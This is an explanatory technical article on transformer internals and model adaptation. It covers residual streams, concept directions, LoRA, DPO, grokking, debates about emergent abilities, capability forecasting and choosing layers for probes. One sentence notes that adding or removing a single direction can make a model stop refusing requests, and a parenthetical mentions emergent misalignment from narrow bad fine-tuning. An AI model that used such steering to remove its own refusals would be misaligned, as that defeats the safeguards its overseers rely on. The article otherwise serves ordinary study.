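# Reading the intermediate layers of large pretrained networks to guide fine-tuning and other adaptation

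## What are intermediate representations, and how is a pretrained model adapted?

A large neural network processes its input through a sequence of layers, each building on the output of the one before. An intermediate representation is the vector of numbers, also called activations, that a layer between the input and the final output computes for a piece of input. A pretrained model has already been trained on a very large body of general data, usually to predict the next piece of text. Most people adapt such a model before using it, for example to sort support tickets or turn questions into database queries.

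Engineers usually adapt a model by collecting examples, letting an optimiser change the weights (the numbers a network learns in training), and checking only the outputs, not the internal states. Interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, could make this process better informed. For example, someone who knew what layer 12 represents might know whether to train it or leave it unchanged.

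### One sentence through a transformer

The transformer is the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Suppose a transformer has to predict what comes after "The capital of France is". A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table called the embedding then replaces each token with a vector of length $d$, which ranges from hundreds in small models up to tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). If the text has five tokens and $d$ is 4,096, the model starts with five vectors of 4,096 numbers each.

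These vectors are the initial state of the residual stream, the running vector at each position from which every layer takes its input and to which it adds its output. A layer has two blocks, an attention block and then an MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the computation of layer $\ell$ as

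$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each block.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention block has several heads that work in parallel. At every position, each head multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. At "is", the head scores that position's query against the keys at the same position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. It then maps the result back to 4,096 dimensions and adds it to the stream at "is". A head that gives most of its weight to "France" would carry information about France to the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

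The MLP block works on each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. The matrix $W_1$ typically expands the vector to four times its length, here 16,384 numbers, and each of these hidden units is an MLP neuron. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, its column of $W_2$, in proportion to its activation. Barez and colleagues attribute the transformation of features and much of the retrieval of facts to MLP blocks, so the step from "capital" and "France" towards "Paris" plausibly happens there. In a real model many heads and layers contribute, and the simplified version above is only an illustration.

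After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at "is" into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. If the model has predicted well, "Paris" gets one of the highest probabilities.

Since every block only adds, the state at any layer equals the original embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far. A contribution from layer 3 is still present at layer 20 unless a later block cancels it. Elhage and colleagues also consider a model with all the blocks removed, which could predict only from the current token. It could learn little more than which tokens often follow others, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A full model uses context only through what its blocks add to the stream.

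### Concepts as directions

There is no reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to stand for a concept such as "France". Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. A direction, meaning a fixed combination of coordinates, is a better candidate for carrying a concept. The linear representation hypothesis holds that many concepts correspond to directions, in the sense that projecting an activation onto the direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of the direction to the activation changes that strength.

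Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Let the unit vector $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ stand for formality, and let $b = (1, 1)$ be a baseline that does not depend on the input. With the formulas in *Do You CARE to Generalize* (2026), an activation $h = (3, 2)$ has formality

$$(h - b)\cdot v = 2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2.$$

Adding $3v$ raises this to 5 and gives $(3.8, 3.4)$. If a second concept's direction is at a right angle to $v$, such as $(-0.8, 0.6)$, its value stays at $-1$. But if its direction is $(1, 0)$, its value rises from 2 to 3.8, although the edit wasn't meant to change it. A model that represents more concepts than it has dimensions cannot keep them all at right angles, so some interference of this kind is unavoidable.

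In a real model, $v$ is not known in advance. One way to estimate it is to take pairs of inputs that differ in a single concept and subtract their representations. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives the classic example, in which "men" minus "women" is close to "king" minus "queen", so the difference serves as a gender direction. Less obvious concepts can behave the same way. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory and mechanisms in language models, describes 2023 work in which Marks and Tegmark found a "truth direction" that separated true from false statements across different topics and datasets.

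The strong form of the hypothesis holds that every concept is a direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls this almost certainly false for transformer language models. Some concepts, for instance, lie along curved surfaces. Much evidence supports the weak form, that directions approximate some concepts well over a useful range. Even then, a direction may capture only part of how a model represents a concept. Adding or removing one direction can make a model refuse requests or stop refusing them, but Barez and colleagues note that the model may also represent refusal in other ways that nobody has yet identified.

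### Ways to adapt a pretrained model

The method that takes the least compute leaves the network's weights unchanged. It runs each training example through the model, saves the vector at one chosen layer, and fits a small classifier to these vectors, such as logistic regression with $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + c)$, where $\sigma$ here converts a number into a probability. With 4,096-dimensional activations, this means training 4,097 numbers. The same kind of classifier, called a probe, is also used to test what a layer encodes. It can label text but cannot change what the model writes.

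Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, can. It continues training on pairs of an input $x$ and a wanted output $y$, and adjusts the weights to raise

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

the log-probability of each token of the wanted output given the input and the output so far. When every weight may change, this is full fine-tuning. It is expensive in a way that gets worse with scale, because each task ends up with its own complete copy of the model. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, one copy takes 350 GB.

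Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a way around this that has since become the standard one. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction to it, so that the layer uses

$$W + BA,$$

where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. Their shared inner dimension $r$ is the rank. (In practice a constant factor, usually $\alpha/r$, scales the correction.) Take a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank 16. $B$ has 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 entries and $A$ has as many again, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers. The full matrix has 16,777,216. That is about 0.8%. For a square matrix the share is $2r/d$, which means that the same rank takes up a larger share of a narrower model.

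For any input, the correction can change the matrix's output only within the space spanned by the 16 columns of $B$. LoRA relies on the assumption that adapting to a task requires changes in only a few directions. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model, and afterwards one can add $BA$ to $W$ and run the result without extra computation. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. When they used rank 4 on two of the attention matrices in each layer, the file stored for each task shrank to 35 MB.

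LoRA also saves computation, though less than you might expect from the parameter count. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) counts the multiplications needed for each $N \times N$ matrix. Full fine-tuning needs $N^2$ for the forward pass, $N^2$ to send the error signal back to earlier layers, and $N^2$ to work out how to change the matrix. LoRA replaces the last $N^2$ with a much smaller number, for a total of $2N^2 + 6Nr$. With $N = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, that is 67% of the multiplications in full fine-tuning.

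LoRA is a strong baseline for most purposes because it needs few resources and usually performs nearly as well as full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues reported that it matched or beat full fine-tuning, though later comparisons mostly find a small deficit. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine models on four datasets from commercial customers. Full fine-tuning reached a validation loss at or below LoRA's in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA at rank 64 recovered a median 98% of the improvement. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which used 10 to 20 random seeds, reports a gap of 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. Thinking Machines found no gap on small and medium datasets when all the layers had adapters, but did find one when the dataset held more information than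 the adapter could store.

Preference training changes the objective instead of the set of trainable numbers, and one can run it with full fine-tuning or with LoRA. Its data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. The older recipe trained a separate reward model on such pairs and then applied reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip both steps and minimise a single loss, averaged over the pairs:

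$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

In this loss, known as DPO, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, normally the model after SFT, and $\beta$ controls how far $\pi$ may move from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. At the start $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bracket becomes 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47. The loss would fall by just as much if the preferred response dropped by 1 and the rejected one by 6, because DPO optimises only the difference between the two changes. Each update still pushes the preferred response up and the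 rejected one down, most strongly on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

All of these methods except the frozen classifier change weights. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes two alternatives alongside them. Prompting changes the input, while activation editing, or steering, changes the model's internal state as it runs. The simplest form of steering adds a direction to that state, as in the two-dimensional example. Steering can be switched off at any time.

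### What would count as guidance

Anyone adapting a model faces four questions that knowledge of its internals might help answer. The first is where to intervene: which layer should feed the classifier, which layers should get adapters, or at which layer to add a vector. The second is what to change there, whether attention matrices, MLP matrices, a few neurons or the activations themselves. The third is which data to train on, since a dataset may teach more than its author intended. The fourth is what side effects the change may have, like the second concept in the example that moved from 2 to 3.8.

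Engineers already decide where to adapt a network mostly by trial and error, without looking inside it. To find out where LoRA adapters belong, researchers at Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, with adapters in different places. Adapters on the attention matrices alone, with 0.25 billion trained parameters, did worse than adapters on the MLP matrices alone, with 0.24 billion. Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters brought no further gain. An interpretability method that recommends particular layers therefore has to do better than putting adapters everywhere, which requires no analysis.

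Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue for this kind of test across the whole field. They object to "grading on a curve", or comparing interpretability methods only with one another. In their view, an insight should beat ordinary prompting or fine-tuning on the usual metric, carry over to other seeds and models, and leave unrelated abilities intact. This bar is hard to meet. They cite AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, on which prompting and fine-tuning often did better than interpretability methods. They do not think all research must meet the bar at once, and exploratory work can be worth doing for its own sake. But a finding is useful for guiding adaptation only if it leads to a better result than a method that ignores the internals and uses the same resources, or to the same result with fewer resources.

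A comparison at equal compute has to include the analysis. If finding the right layer takes dozens of preliminary experiments, the baseline should get the same compute, most obviously for tuning the learning rate, the size of each training step. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) audited 64 studies that proposed improved versions of LoRA and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. It then tuned nine such variants and plain LoRA over the same wide range of learning rates, and the best results of all ten were within 1 to 2% of each other. One of the nine, PiSSA, uses information from inside the network by starting the adapter from the dominant directions of the pretrained weight matrix. Its original paper had reported a gain of around 10% on a set of school mathematics problems. In one of the new comparisons, its best learning rate differed from plain LoRA's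 by a factor of ten, so testing both at any single rate would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

Comparisons with full fine-tuning can mislead in the same way, because its best learning rate is lower than LoRA's, by a factor of about 10 according to Thinking Machines and about 33 according to O'Neill and colleagues. A gain of a point or two is weak evidence that reading a model's internal layers improved fine-tuning if the baseline ran on default settings with one seed.

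## Why does a network's architecture not reveal how it will behave?

An architecture specifies how many layers a network has, how wide they are and which positions can pass information to which. It doesn't specify the weights, which are learned in training. In the sentence about the capital of France, a transformer's architecture allows an attention head to carry information from "France" to "is". Whether a head does this depends on its query and key matrices, which start out random. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore compute quite different things.

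### What the architecture rules out

Some facts do follow from the architecture alone. A transformer applies the same number of layers to an input of ten tokens as to one of ten thousand. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) builds on a 2023 theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal about this fixed depth. If a fixed-depth transformer reads $n$ tokens and stores its numbers with $O(\log n)$ bits of precision, then circuits in a class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$ can compute the result of one forward pass, whatever the transformer's weights. These circuits consist of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, and they have constant depth and a size that grows at most polynomially with $n$.

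Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, such circuits cannot solve some ordinary-looking problems, including deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph. *Let Me Think!* (2025) treats this as evidence that a transformer of bounded depth and polynomial size cannot solve this problem without writing out intermediate steps. Following a path of 1,000 links takes 1,000 layers at one link per layer, but only about 10 if each layer doubles the distance covered. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a depth proportional to $\log n$ is enough for this problem. If the depth is fixed, the width would probably have to grow faster than any polynomial. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), extra width at fixed depth only gives the model more space for intermediate values.

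These theorems describe what a network cannot compute, whatever its weights, as inputs keep getting longer. They don't determine which of the many remaining computations a trained network will perform on inputs of ordinary length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of such results, describes relating them to real trained models as a central challenge.

Inferring an architecture's limits from a trained model's failures is risky. In 2020 the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) recounts that Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, at 540 billion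 parameters.

Quite different architectures can also behave alike. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. LLaMA is a transformer and Mamba is not, yet the two had nearly the same relationship between training loss and test loss when they learned from the same data with the same tokeniser. Pretraining data affected this relationship much more than architecture did.

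### Two ways to add around a clock

Nearly identical architectures can learn different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, in which sums wrap around, so that 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. They used a modulus of 59 instead of 12. They varied a setting called the attention rate, which blends a head's learned attention weights with constant ones. At a rate of 1, the network is an ordinary transformer, and at 0, it gives every position the same weight.

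Many of the networks placed the numbers around a circle in their embeddings. Some then added the angles, as when adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is the same angle as 30°, the position of 1. This Clock algorithm has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention can do.

Other networks averaged the two points instead. The midpoints of 10 and 3, of 5 and 8, and of 0 and 1 all lie on one line through the centre of the circle, and all three pairs sum to 1. The network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. This is the Pizza algorithm, and it needs absolute values, which an MLP block computes easily. The two algorithms give a candidate answer $c$ different scores:

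$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)),$$

where $w$ sets the spacing of the numbers on the circle. On the 12-hour face, the extra factor is 0.97 for 0 and 1 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3. For 1 and 7 it is zero, because these are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line.

In a network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from each circle, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. The network's use of several circles with different spacings compensated for the weak pairs. Accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

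All the networks in the comparison reached 100% validation accuracy, so accuracy did not distinguish them. Low attention rates mostly led to Pizza and high ones to Clock. The boundary between the two was fairly sharp and moved as the networks got wider. Only 34% of the one-layer networks used circles, while the rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

Later work disputes whether Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied whole groups of neurons across hundreds of networks and concluded that both kinds implement the same algorithm through equivalent representations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, while acknowledging that they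 differ at a low level. The disagreement seems to be partly about how detailed a description should be. Under either description, the dependence on $a-b$ is measurable and would matter to anyone who wanted to edit one of the circles. Researchers found even the shared algorithm only by examining trained networks.

### Grokking

A single network can also change its method completely while its architecture stays the same. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with about 227,000 weights on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the others. After around 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs), its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

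Nanda and colleagues worked out that the finished network added using a version of the Clock algorithm with five spacings, or frequencies. They then used these frequencies to measure earlier checkpoints in two ways. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five frequencies in the network's output and measured how well it still performed. For the excluded loss, they removed only those frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs. A network that has memorised its answers barely relies on the five frequencies, so its excluded loss is low.

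The two measures showed that the network had been changing steadily before the sudden jump. Until epoch 1,400, it memorised the training answers. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The network was building the circuit for addition but still getting unseen pairs wrong. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay, a constant pull towards smaller weights, removed the memorised answers, and the test loss dropped.

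The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. The same architecture trained on the same data can thus either memorise the answers or learn to add, depending on a training setting. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) recounts that researchers soon found grokking in other kinds of network, though some had suspected that the transformer architecture caused it. Barez and colleagues add that changing the size of the initial weights can induce or eliminate grokking.

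Computing either measure, though, requires the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues got from the finished network. They could therefore explain the jump afterwards but could not predict when it would happen.

### Do abilities appear abruptly as models grow?

A similar question arises when comparing models of different sizes. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and listed dozens of examples. (Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour, is a separate phenomenon.) GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than chance, while models of 70 to 280 billion scored much higher.

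Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the way researchers scored the answers had created most of these jumps. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as a power of the number of parameters $N$. The probability of getting one token right is then $p = \exp(-(N/c)^{\alpha})$, with $\alpha$ negative, and this rises smoothly too. If a test gives credit only when all $L$ tokens of the answer are right, and errors are independent, accuracy is about $p^L$. For an answer of ten tokens:

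| Accuracy per token | All ten tokens right | Wrong tokens on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

The last column shows steady progress by the same models that seem to make a sudden breakthrough in the middle column. Errors are not independent, but the approximation fits well enough. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong digits in GPT-3's arithmetic instead of requiring exact answers, the jumps disappeared. With a larger test set, even the small models scored above chance on exact answers. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had annotated in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

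Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact match can hide gradual gains, but that it could not be the whole explanation because many of the jumps occurred on classification tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues gave a related explanation for multiple choice, where a model gets no credit until the right option becomes its top choice. The probability it assigns to that option can therefore rise for a long time without affecting the score.

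Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested that answer in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and compared them by pretraining loss instead of size. Scores improved from the start on eight of twelve benchmarks. On the other four, which were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval and two sets of school mathematics problems, all three models stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold remained when they repeated the MMLU and C-Eval analysis with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and a squared-error score.

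The metric argument explains the long exact-match answers well but leaves at least these two exams unexplained. The jump can still matter, too. If a model writes database queries and one wrong token breaks a query, the middle column of the table is the one its users care about. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that choosing a metric also involves deciding what counts as mastering a task.

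### The same recipe with different seeds

Most of these comparisons used one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 copies of a small transformer at each size to do addition. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. They were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that handled the longer sums and one that mostly failed.

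As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. If the chance of success goes from 40% at one size to 60% at the next, someone who trains a single model at each size may see an ability appear suddenly. Successful and failed runs still formed two separate groups when the models were scored by their worst per-token loss. Because that measure is continuous, thresholds in the metric cannot explain the split. The architecture still imposed some limits, since single-layer models failed on longer sums however wide they were.

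A model that fails a test may have learned a different rule perfectly well. Zhao and colleagues trained six-layer models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct rule of English and a shortcut based on word order. On test sentences where the two gave different answers, most random seeds produced models that scored 100%, but some produced models that scored 0% because they had learned the shortcut.

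They also tested a real language model, though less directly. They reset the last attention layer and output matrix of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, and continued its training with 80 different seeds. When 10% of the data came from MMLU, one group of runs ended near 0% on the exam and another at 25% or more. Guessing would score 25%, so success here mostly meant learning to answer in the right format. Qwen2.5-1.5B succeeded with every seed. One failed fine-tuning run is therefore weak evidence that a small model cannot learn a task.

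Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found the same randomness in ordinary pretraining and traced it to a cause. They used Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned it, though at different points in training, and some of the smaller models never did.

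In each case the probability of the right token rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. This probability is a continuous measure of a single token, so neither half of the metric argument applies. Baherwani and colleagues then imposed the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint on the earlier one, and this alone recovered most of the gain. The earlier model lacked heads that attended to the right positions, but it already had nearly everything else it needed for the task.

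### What can be forecast now

Pretraining loss is the easiest thing to predict. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) showed that smooth laws relating loss to scale hold in models with as few as 4 million parameters, if the models are tuned thoroughly. They could not fit a reliable law with 16 combinations of training settings per model size, but they got an accurate one with 256. *Meta Models* (2026) reports a forecast fixed when Marin, a large public training run, was 3.84% complete. The next 14 measurements all fell within the predicted intervals, with an average error of 0.022, compared with 0.058 for the project's own scaling law. The run crashed soon after the 14.6% mark, so the forecast of the final loss remains untested.

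Specific abilities are harder to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them. Measuring the loss on a different text collection could reverse which pretraining data looked better. This is compatible with what Du and colleagues found. Two models with equal loss on the same data may well have equal abilities, but we can't infer from this what a model will be able to do at a loss no model has yet reached. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that fine-tuning and other training after pretraining add further variation among models that used similar compute.

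Broad trends across commercial models are smoother. *BRIDGE* (2026) measures a task's length by how long a person would need to do it, and estimates that the length leading models can complete half the time doubles about every six months. For models released in 2025, it was between 1 and 2.5 hours. Such a trend is little help in predicting any particular skill, and outsiders can rarely relate it to scale. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) found no training-compute estimate for any closed 2026 model in its sample.

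*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) offers the clearest test so far of whether looking inside a network can predict its behavior better than its architecture can. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds and tracked when they acquired induction, the ability to notice that the current token appeared earlier and predict whatever followed it then. Induction relies on an attention head that attends to the previous token, and this head forms first. The networks acquired induction after 5,650 to 7,400 steps, and when each one's previous-token head formed predicted the order almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.977).

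A rule based on the training loss, with a threshold chosen in hindsight, ranked the runs as well as the internal signal did. But its median warning was 50 steps, compared with 975 for the internal signal. Howe then applied the internal-signal rule, unchanged, to new runs. Its predicted intervals were right for all 10 seeds of a wider model and for 9 of 10 in a new artificial language. The previous-token head also appeared before induction in the public checkpoints of Pythia and of two generations of OLMo, another open model family.

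Howe set out to break the rule and succeeded, using a language where attending to the previous token is useful in itself. The previous-token head formed in all ten runs that had no way of learning induction, giving a false alarm each time. Requiring an early behavioural sign as well removed the false alarms. Halving the learning rate or the batch size multiplied the warning time by about 2.3, so a fixed number of steps was a poor predictor of when the ability would appear. A proportion worked better, since the signal usually came after about 84% of the steps needed to reach the ability.

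All of this depended on knowing beforehand which head to watch. Howe limits the result to small models and to abilities with a known precursor. For a team to predict whether its own data will teach a model a new skill, it would first have to find the circuit behind that skill.

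## What do the layers encode, and which layer serves a new task best?

Choosing a layer is easier than finding the circuit behind a skill. An engineer can fit a small classifier to the outputs of each layer of a frozen model and compare the scores. Most people skip this step and use the last layer, even though representations in many models don't keep improving with depth.

### How content changes with depth

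Multilingual language models show the change most clearly, because they can receive the same content in different languages. *LangFIR* (2026) summarises 2024 work by Wendler and colleagues on models trained mostly on English, such as Meta's Llama 2. Early layers encode general properties of the words, middle layers map the text into a space of concepts aligned with English, and late layers move towards the words of the output language. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) cites four other studies that propose much the same three stages.

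"The shop is closed" and its Japanese translation share no words, so their vectors are unlikely to be similar in the first layers. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) compares sentences with their translations across the later layers of LLaMA3-8B and Aya Expanse 8B. For each English sentence, it finds the five nearest neighbours, finds the translation's five nearest neighbours among sentences in the other language, and counts how many match. The overlap between English and Italian, Dutch, Japanese or Korean peaked in the middle layers.

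This shared space often centers on English, but it can form without it. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained a GPT-2 on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese, and no English. The model's features were still most multilingual in layers 5 and 6, and more language-specific in earlier and later layers. The paper calls this pattern a fundamental architectural property. The experiment rules out English dominance as the cause, but it can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training objective, and representations in some vision transformers change quite differently with depth.

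The boundaries between the stages are also blurry. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features. Of two million such features in Llama 3.2 1B, 540 were specific to a language, mostly in the middle to late layers, while features shared by 9 to 15 languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) found language-specific features in every part of the network. A shared space also isn't necessarily neutral. In the bilingual models of *Double Trouble* (2026), the second language shifted the positions of English concepts, most in the middle layers.

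In a vision transformer, the tokens are patches of an image, plus an extra token, CLS, that summarizes the image. Early layers represent edges and textures, and later ones represent objects and other high-level content (Ciernik, Morik and colleagues, *Beyond the Final Layer*, 2026).

The last layers of a language model are more specialized than earlier ones, because the model uses the final vector to score every possible next token. After "I was charged twice for the same", the final vector should make words like "order" likely. Sorting support tickets instead requires recognizing that the message is about billing, which an earlier layer may represent more clearly.

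### Middle layers against the last

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. They used each layer's activations as embeddings (vectors that stand for whole texts) and scored them on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. The tasks included sorting banking queries by intent, grouping scientific papers by subject, finding duplicate questions and rating how similar two sentences are. They tested quite different kinds of models, including Pythia, Llama 3, the non-transformer Mamba, BERT (a transformer that reads in both directions and fills in masked words) and LLM2Vec models (language models converted to read in both directions).

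On nearly every task, at least one intermediate layer performed better than the last layer. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often about halfway through the network.

Picking the best of some twenty layers after seeing the scores slightly overstates how good that layer is, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. But middle layers also do best when the choice is fixed beforehand. *TILE* (2026), a method that uses language models to represent the text in tables, selects one layer per model on 27 datasets and then uses that layer throughout. In all seven language models tested, quality rose steeply through the early layers, levelled off around the middle and fell towards the output. Every selected layer was in the middle third, such as layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The search took little compute because a single pass through the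 model yields the activations of all layers.

The best depth still depends on how one reads the model, and using only the last layer may lose a lot or almost nothing. *ReverseEOL* (2026) reports that with prompts designed to draw out a sentence's meaning, the last layer was consistently worse than some earlier layer on sentence similarity, but the second-to-last layer was usually the best or close to it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) also finds that an interior layer best predicts properties of the input, though the last layer is typically about as good.

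### Measuring a layer without labels

Skean and colleagues wanted to explain the advantage as well as record it, and used seven measures of representation quality that need no labels. Several build on one quantity. Stack the token vectors of a text at one layer into a matrix $Z$, and compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $ZZ^\top$, which show how the vectors spread over different directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares $p_i$ that add up to one. The matrix-based entropy, in the version they mostly used, is

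$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i .$$

If four token vectors of equal length point the same way, one share is 1 and the entropy $S$ is 0. If they are at right angles to each other, each share is 1/4 and the entropy is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. In both cases, $e^S$ gives the number of directions in use, 1 and 4. Low entropy therefore means the layer has compressed the text into a few directions.

Prompt entropy applies this measure to the tokens of one text. Dataset entropy first averages each text into a single vector, then measures how widely the texts spread. Effective rank is a closely related count of the directions in use. Curvature treats the tokens as points along a path and measures the average angle between consecutive steps, so a straight path scores zero.

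The other three measures test whether a representation stays similar when the input changes slightly. Skean and colleagues made two corrupted copies of each text by splitting words, swapping characters and adding typing errors. InfoNCE is a loss that is low when each copy is closer to the other copy of the same text than to copies of other texts. LiDAR compares the spread between texts with the spread between copies of the same text. DiME uses matrix-based entropy to compare the true pairs of copies with random pairings.

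Their theory connects these measures. For $N$ texts,

$$\log N - \mathrm{InfoNCE} \le I(X;Z) \le H(Z),$$

where $I(X;Z)$ is the information that the representation carries about the input and $H(Z)$ corresponds to dataset entropy. To tell 1,000 texts apart almost perfectly, with a loss near zero, a layer needs an entropy of at least about $\log 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$. It can discard typing errors, but if it compresses too much, different texts become indistinguishable. Skean and colleagues argue that middle layers often strike the best balance.

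The strongest support for this account comes from Pythia, whose prompt entropy dips sharply in the middle layers. The dip deepens during training and is more pronounced in larger models. It comes mainly from the step that adds a block's output to the residual stream. When Skean and colleagues gave the model text with increasing numbers of repeated tokens, entropy fell most in the middle layers, whereas random tokens raised it mainly in the first few. Across the layers of Pythia-410M, all the measures tracked average task performance, and DiME tracked it most closely.

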